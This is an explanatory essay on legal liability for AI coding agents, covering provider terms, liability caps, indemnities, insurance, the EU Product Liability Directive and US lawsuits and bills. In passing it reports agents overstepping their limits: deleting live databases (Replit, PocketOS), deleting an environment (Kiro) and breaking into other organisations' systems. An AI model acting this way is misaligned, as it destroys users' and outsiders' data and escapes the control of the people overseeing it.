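OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have a similar section covering "dots", a kind of autonomous agent, and "related agentic features". The section dates from 30 September, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to contracts. Users are responsible for what these agents do on their behalf, and must set limits and review the agents' actions. The wording seems broad enough to include coding agents, although OpenAI has a separate section on Codex, which warns only that generated code may be subject to other people's licences.

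Cursor's *Terms of Service* still uses the vocabulary of autocomplete, calling code that the product produces a "Suggestion" even when it runs without anyone reviewing it. Under the terms, users who turn on automatic execution accept all the risks, including system outages and lost data.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses, have no clause specifically on an agent's actions. They leave the customer to decide whether a person should review an output before it is used, and they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, which probably includes whatever an agent does.

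### Caps and indemnities

A liability cap is the most a provider will pay a customer, however large the loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually when an outsider makes a claim against them. Suppose a billing company's agent wrongly rewrites ten thousand invoices. The cap would limit how much the company could recover from the provider. If the people who received the invoices sued the provider, an indemnity might oblige the company to pay the provider's legal fees and any damages.

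Cursor has a separate contract for businesses, Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*. It differs from the individual terms in much the same way as Anthropic's business contract does:

| Contract | Cap on what the provider pays | Claims the customer must cover | Claims the provider must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | almost any claim related to using the service or its actions | none |
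| Cursor, individuals | six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | misuse, breaches of the terms or the law, infringing inputs | none |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | the customer's inputs and data, prohibited uses | infringement of intellectual property |
| Cursor, businesses | 12 months' fees | infringing data, use that breaks the agreement | infringement of intellectual property |

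Someone paying $20 a month would have a cap of $120. A business paying $50,000 a year would have a much higher cap, but it might still recover nothing for a deleted database, because Cursor excludes liability for lost data, revenue and profits. Anthropic also excludes liability for lost data and profits. For services still in beta or preview, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

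In August 2026 Cursor replaced private arbitration with lawsuits in the courts of two Texas counties, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Even a small claim may therefore be inconvenient to bring, since few individuals would travel to Texas over $120.

Treude contrasts Cursor and Replit, which require indemnities from users, with Anthropic, which caps its liability. But Anthropic's terms for individuals include an indemnity as well as a cap, and the indemnity is broader than the one Cursor now requires. Replit's is also broad. Its August 2025 terms, issued a few weeks after its agent deleted Lemkin's database, required users to cover "any loss or damage" that Replit incurred because of their use of the platform.

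Business customers do get one valuable promise in return. The provider will defend them and pay the damages if, for example, a third party claims that the output infringes its copyright. Anthropic's and Cursor's business contracts both exempt this promise from the cap, so a provider may owe an unlimited amount if its model copies somebody's function. The cap of a year's fees still applies if the function doesn't work.

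All of these promises have exceptions. OpenAI won't cover its API and enterprise customers if they ignored or switched off relevant safety features, or if they should have known the output was likely to infringe. It also excludes output the customer has modified or combined with non-OpenAI products. Read literally, that could exclude most code, because programmers nearly always combine a new function with an existing program. Anthropic and Cursor have narrower versions of this exception, which apply only if the alleged infringement is connected with the change or combination.

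It makes sense for providers to take on the copyright risk, since they choose the training data and customers can't inspect it. The same reasoning supports making customers responsible for an agent's permissions, which they can inspect and the provider often can't. It is less clear who should bear the risk when the model makes a bad choice within those permissions, because the provider trained the model but the customer decided where to let it work.

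### Is delegating a task the same as using a tool?

The contracts call these products "Services", which mostly means hosted software. But Anthropic also describes an agent as taking actions "on your behalf", which is a service in the sense of work done for someone. The user is then responsible for those actions much as if they had done them personally.

Treude objects that this treats "delegation" as "use". Someone who accepts one line of autocomplete and someone who hands over a whole repair bear the same responsibility, however much the agent did by itself. The terms also assume that users can check the output, which gets harder as agents do more. Anthropic's own experiment with permission prompts, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, supports this.

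Treude would separate responsibility for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change and releasing it. Software could help by recording the prompts, commands and model versions behind each change. A public record of this kind might have shown who or what chose to delete the environment in the Kiro outage, and whether anyone approved it. It would still have left open who should pay, and Treude doesn't argue that providers should bear more of the cost.

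Providers argue that users control what makes an agent dangerous. OpenAI notes in its terms that users decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets. A provider sells similar agents to students and banks, and may not know whether a database holds test data or a company's only copy of its invoices. Anthropic and Cursor state that they would not offer their services to individuals on these terms without the limits on liability. If providers had to cover every loss, they would probably charge much more or keep agents away from live systems.

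Cat Wu, the project manager of Claude Code, took the same position in a 2025 interview with the Associated Press, saying that responsibility "is in the hands of the engineers" (O'Brien, 2025, *Engineers buck against 'vibe-coding' label*). She also said that users no longer look at every line of code and instead try to communicate a higher-level goal. Engineers can accept responsibility for code they haven't read, but they are then answering for work they didn't do themselves.

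The argument from control is strong for permissions and weaker for safeguards that the provider runs. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used auto mode, in which an Anthropic model decides whether to approve most risky actions. The consumer terms, which took effect ten months earlier, make the user responsible for every action, regardless of who or what approved it. Users can turn auto mode off, so they keep some control, but many will never have chosen it.

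The providers are right that delegating a job doesn't normally free a person from responsibility to others. A shop that hires a carpenter may have to compensate a customer injured by a badly fixed shelf, but it can usually then try to recover the money from the carpenter. A coding agent's user has the same responsibility to outsiders, but the provider's disclaimers and liability cap remove most of the user's claim against the provider, to the extent the law allows.

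### What a service contract can promise

A service-level agreement is a provider's promise about how well a hosted service runs, usually how much of the time it is available. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the provider misses the target, customers typically get a credit on their next bill. An agent could delete the wrong database without putting the provider in breach of such an agreement, because the service was running normally.

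Some business contracts give the customer a little more protection. Cursor warrants that its product will perform substantially as its documentation describes, and OpenAI's 2025 business agreement had a similar clause. If an agent deleted files without a confirmation step described in the documentation, the customer might have a claim. But Cursor does not warrant that its product will "achieve any intended result", so a customer would have no claim under the documentation warranty if the agent worked as described but got the leap-year rule wrong.

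A contractor can guarantee a result. For example, a freelance programmer might guarantee that a program will calculate due dates correctly in leap years, and agree to fix any mistakes for free. Human contractors also use disclaimers and caps on liability, and many promise very little, but a customer can often negotiate a warranty for a specific job, which a provider's standard terms don't offer.

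### Paying by result

A provider could also share the risk through outcome-based pricing. Customers then pay for what an agent achieves, such as each customer-service request it resolves, as Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* explains. This model is widely used in customer support. Zendesk charges $1.50 to $2 per resolution, according to Trends.vc's *Outcome-Based Pricing*.

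Providers of coding agents more often charge for the amount of work the agent does. OpenAI bills Codex by the token on its usage-based enterprise plans. Trends.vc reports that Cognition's Devin costs $2.25 for about 15 minutes of work, or roughly $9 an hour. That resembles a contractor's hourly rate, but Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all uses of the service. Another agent, Cosine Genie, has a flat rate per task. Customers don't pay more when the agent takes a long time, but they may still pay for tasks it fails to complete.

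OpenAI may be moving towards payment by result. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* summarises a report by The Information that OpenAI has begun letting some of its largest customers pay only when its AI completes the job. OpenAI has not announced the arrangement, its terms are unknown, and the report's example is again customer support.

Code is harder to price by outcome because success is harder to recognise. A support request is usually finished when the customer stops asking, but a repair to the billing program might pass every test this year and still cause wrong due dates in 2100. Outcome pricing also puts only the provider's fee at risk. If a $5 repair fails, the provider loses $5, but the company still has to refund its customers' late fees.

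### Insurance for agents

Insurers come closer to covering the damage. The startup AIUC combines a safety standard for agents, independent audits in which auditors try to make them fail, and liability insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that the insurance covers both customers and vendors if an agent causes harm, and that safer agents cost less to insure. Fortune's examples are a sales agent that exposes personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. A coding agent that destroys a database would be a similar case, but coverage would depend on the policy's wording.

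Another startup, Klaimee, offers liability insurance and a financial guarantee for agents. It first asks a company 30 questions about how it governs its agent and tests the agent's behaviour. Klaimee tells customers that neither cyber insurance nor errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, will pay for an agent's failures. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and actual coverage is more mixed. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while coverage for some is unclear because older policies don't mention AI.

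An older insurance policy might not cover an incident like the PocketOS deletion. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that the deletion involved no attack, malware or ransom demand. Insurers may also disagree about whose policy should pay. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that AIUC expects businesses to blame an agent's developer and developers to reply that the customer configured it badly.

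A user who buys the insurance still bears the risk and pays a premium to limit it. A provider that bought insurance and agreed to compensate its customers would be taking responsibility for the agent's work, as a good contractor does.

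## Liability law: is an AI system a product or a service?

A provider's terms bind only the people who accept them. Somebody injured by a faulty app never agreed to the terms of the coding assistant that helped to write it, and a court may not enforce every clause against a customer who did. Their claims depend on liability law, under which the maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, but the supplier of a service is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care.

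The difference could matter a great deal for coding agents, because an agent may delete the wrong files even after thorough testing. If the provider is liable only for carelessness, it can cite that testing in its defense. Under strict liability, that defense fails if the injured person can show that the agent was defective.

### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union has settled much of the question by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted. Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026.

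The directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules continued for those placed before that date. Read literally, neither set of rules covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

Under the directive, an AI system is a product whether it runs on a laptop, in the cloud or as "software as a service", so hosting the model doesn't exempt a provider from strict liability. The directive does not apply to "services as such", but it treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs the service to work and the manufacturer controls it. The directive's examples include live traffic data for a navigation system.

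These rules still do not cover services that people perform for others. A freelance programmer who reviews a company's billing program provides a service, even if an AI agent did most of the reading. If the freelancer sells the company a finished program, that program is a product.

Information is not a product either, and the directive gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. This exclusion matters for coding assistants because they mostly produce source code. The assistant is a product, but a function it suggests is arguably only information until somebody runs it. With completion and chat, a person normally runs the code. An agent can run commands itself, including ones that delete files, so its provider has a weaker argument that it supplied only text.

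Two other limits could leave some agents outside the new rules, at least for a while:

- **Older products.** Copilot and Claude Code were on sale long before December 2026. A substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can turn an old product into a new one. Adding an agent to a program that only completed code might qualify, since it changes the program's purpose and creates new dangers. A routine update probably would not. Courts will have to decide where a product that changes every week falls.
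- **Free software.** The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for its defects. A programmer who runs a volunteers' agent on their own machine has the control that Stallman wants them to have, but may have no manufacturer to sue.

The exemption depends on whether the activity is commercial, so giving software away doesn't guarantee it. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small businesses, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that the exemption would cover a free program offered on a company's website.

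### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It can do its job badly without being defective in this sense. An agent that writes the short leap-year rule has done its job badly, but the resulting late fees on a few invoices are not a safety problem.

Courts are to consider what the public at large may expect, given the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use. Some of the directive's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, help people harmed by agents. One states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". In a case like the Kiro outage, where it was hard to call the deletion a malfunction, a claimant could argue that the agent was unsafe without showing that it departed from its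 design. The provider might reply that this recital mainly concerns products that keep learning after they are sold, which a coding agent's model normally doesn't do.

Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, and the directive's example is a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Both points could weaken a defence based on permission prompts. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, so providers can foresee that many users will do the same.

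If a product exists to prevent damage, a court should take into account its failure to do so. The recital's example is a smoke alarm, and the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode has a similar purpose. Missing a dangerous command wouldn't necessarily prove the check defective, since people may not be entitled to expect it to be perfect.

Improving a product later doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective. So Replit's decision to separate test databases from live ones would not have been enough to win a case against it, although a claimant could still argue that the original design was unsafe.

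### Which losses count

Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, have a right to compensation under the directive. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless someone used the data for work

The last two exceptions treat mixed use differently. Suppose a defective product sets fire to a laptop that a translator uses for both work and family life. The laptop is covered because its use was mixed, but a spreadsheet on it used for both household and business accounts is not, because any professional use excludes data.

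Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability under the directive on their own, though a person may be able to claim for them under other laws. The customers who paid incorrect late fees would therefore have to use those other laws to try to recover their money.

Where the directive applies, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The caps in Anthropic's and Cursor's terms for individuals would have no effect on such a claim. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the damage.

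### Proving the case

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be difficult with an agent if the provider held the only detailed record of what happened. But under the directive, once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which might include a log of the agent's commands. If the provider doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

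A court must also presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When proof remains excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

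A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. A provider would struggle to use this defence for an agent that deletes live data, because the Replit incident made that danger public in July 2025.

Claimants must start a claim within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to claim also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. If a medical app sold in 2027 contained the short leap-year rule and harmed somebody in 2100, the claim would be decades too late.

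### Three accidents

| What happens | Who is the manufacturer? | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a firm's database | The agent's provider | No, because the victim is a company and the data are for work |
| An agent deletes a private person's photographs | The agent's provider, and possibly the model's developer | Yes, if the agent was defective and the loss has a monetary value or national law compensates non-material loss |
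| An app containing generated code injures someone | The company that sells the app | Yes, against that company if the app was defective; a claim against the assistant's provider is uncertain |

If PocketOS had been a European company when it lost its data, the directive would not have covered the loss, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for work. The second rule would also prevent a self-employed person from claiming for a business database. The company or the self-employed person could sue for breach of contract or negligence, but the provider could then rely on its disclaimers and liability cap. The EU's strict liability rules therefore leave out the loss that agents have most visibly caused so far.

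Suppose someone building a family website at home asks an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes their wedding pictures. The directive covers this kind of loss because the data are private. The owner could claim the cost of recovering the files, but if a backup exists and restoring it costs nothing, there may be no material loss. Without a backup, the owner can't buy replacements, and compensation for distress depends on national law. A wedding photographer who lost the same files could not claim compensation for the data under the directive.

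The provider would probably argue that the user asked for more disk space and allowed the agent to delete files without asking. The user could answer that people don't expect such a request to delete their only photographs. If the user had turned off every safeguard, a court might find the agent defective but still reduce the award.

More than one company may count as the manufacturer of an agent. If the agent combines one company's harness with another's model, the harness company is the manufacturer of the whole product. The model company is also liable if its model was a defective component. The user could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. A company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as its manufacturer, even if another company built it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point to businesses that resell agents.

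Suppose a startup sells an app that calculates insulin doses, and a coding assistant wrote the function that converts blood sugar readings from one unit to another. The function is wrong, and a user takes an overdose. The startup made the app, so it is the manufacturer. It can't defend itself by showing that a model wrote the function or that its engineers reviewed the code carefully.

The injured person might also sue the assistant's provider, perhaps because the startup has gone bankrupt. They could argue that the function was a defective component of the app. The provider would reply that it supplied only source code, and the injured person would answer that the code was running software by the time it caused the injury. Alternatively, the injured person could argue that the assistant itself is a defective product. They would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect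 safe code from an assistant even when a company has chosen to review, build and sell the result. The directive doesn't clearly resolve either argument.

If only the startup is liable, it would owe the injured person full compensation regardless of fault. It may try to recover its costs from the provider, whose model made the mistake, but their contract will probably cap the claim at a year's fees, which would cover little of the compensation.

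Many small developers will be in the startup's position. Januschewsky, who works in communications, builds software with Claude Code and planned to start testing an email app with other users in mid-December 2026, days after the new rules take effect. Januschewsky's other programs are for personal use and never go on the market. Supplying the email app to others as part of a business makes Januschewsky liable as its manufacturer, including for code that an agent may have written.

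### Member states' progress

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national legislation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their legislation with fewer than four months left before the deadline. Twelve member states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

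Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't directly enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough if the existing law leaves out software or lost data.

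The national laws should be nearly identical, because states may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it. But Reed Smith found differences. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, an exception the directive allows. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions about defects and causes. It is less clear whether the directive permits this wording, which could matter in a dispute over what an agent did.

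### The debate over separate AI liability rules

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's breach of a duty of care caused an AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

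Incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems revived interest in new AI liability rules. In the European Parliament on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for such rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

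Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on behalf of the Commission. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes him as citing "a big reluctance" among national governments. He also said that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that its fines punish companies without compensating victims, who may still be unable to prove fault or causation.

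The charger is not the best example of a gap, because the product liability directive already covers AI software that injures someone or damages their home. It is much weaker on harm during testing. A manufacturer is not liable under it for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service. Van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover development and testing as well. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says some members of parliament see a gap in the protection of people and businesses from AI companies' experiments. Uuk was speaking in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

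If the 2022 proposal were revived unchanged, a business whose systems were damaged by a stranger's agent would find it easier to prove its case, because the proposal covered companies as well as individuals. But it applied only to claims outside contract, so a firm whose own agent deleted its database would still face the terms it had accepted. To protect such firms, a law would have to restrict those terms or extend strict liability to business losses, and either change would probably make agents more expensive.

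### *Garcia* and the design of a chatbot

In the United States, product liability is mostly governed by state law, and courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for tangible goods. Software has been a borderline case for decades. Two lawsuits against AI companies, neither concerning a coding assistant, show how claimants can describe the same kind of technology as a product or as something closer to a professional service.

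Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. Garcia argued that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Character.AI was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, such as inadequate age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

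This distinction resembles the EU's line between software and information. Under it, a claim that a coding agent's harness should have required confirmation before deleting a database would be stronger than a claim that the model suggested a bad function, because the second claim is about the content of the output. Many real cases would involve both kinds of complaint, as when the model generates a destructive command and the harness does not block it.

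*Garcia* is a limited precedent that other courts don't have to follow. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, without publishing the terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Classifying an AI system as a product would also help a business that sues less than it might seem. Many American courts judge a product's design by whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the danger, which raises some of the same questions as a negligence claim. They also generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases, leaving these to contract law. A firm that lost its database could therefore struggle to recover its losses through product liability, as in Europe.

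### *Nippon Life* and professional work

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026. According to its complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim against the insurer used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case and then to produce many legal filings. Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay the cost of dealing with them. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence.

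The last accusation is that ChatGPT did a lawyer's work, which is closer to a claim about a service than to one about a defective product. In an ordinary malpractice claim, clients sue their own lawyer for careless work, but Nippon Life was the woman's opponent. OpenAI can argue that she herself decided to file the documents, much as a programmer decides whether to use code from a chat assistant.

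The theory would be hard to apply to programming. Lawyers need a licence and owe professional duties that courts have defined over centuries. Programmers generally don't need a licence, and most American courts have refused to recognise a separate claim for "computer malpractice". If a court called a coding agent a service, its provider would probably face an ordinary negligence claim, and the customer's contract might limit that claim.

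### New American rules

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide. It would let people sue developers in federal court on grounds including defective design and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability, which could change the terms now offered with coding agents.

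Senators have since discussed going further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused. Under such a law, a company could face a claim for what its agent did to outsiders, even if the provider was also liable.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot claim in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. If a company used an AI agent that wiped a customer's server, neither the company nor the agent's provider could defend itself by saying that the agent had made its own decision.

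AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable or decide whether AI is a product. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the damage, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. For example, a provider could blame the permissions its customer chose, and the customer could blame the agent's design.

No American court appears to have decided yet whether a coding agent is a product or a service when it causes damage. The best-known lawsuit over a coding assistant, *Doe v. GitHub*, began in 2022 and concerns a different kind of harm, as programmers accuse GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI of letting Copilot reproduce open-source code without the credit and licence terms its authors required. Disputes over deleted databases may seldom produce a ruling, because a customer whose claim is capped has little reason to pay for a long case. A clearer test could come from an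 outsider who never accepted the provider's terms, such as a person injured by an app or a company whose server was destroyed by somebody else's agent.
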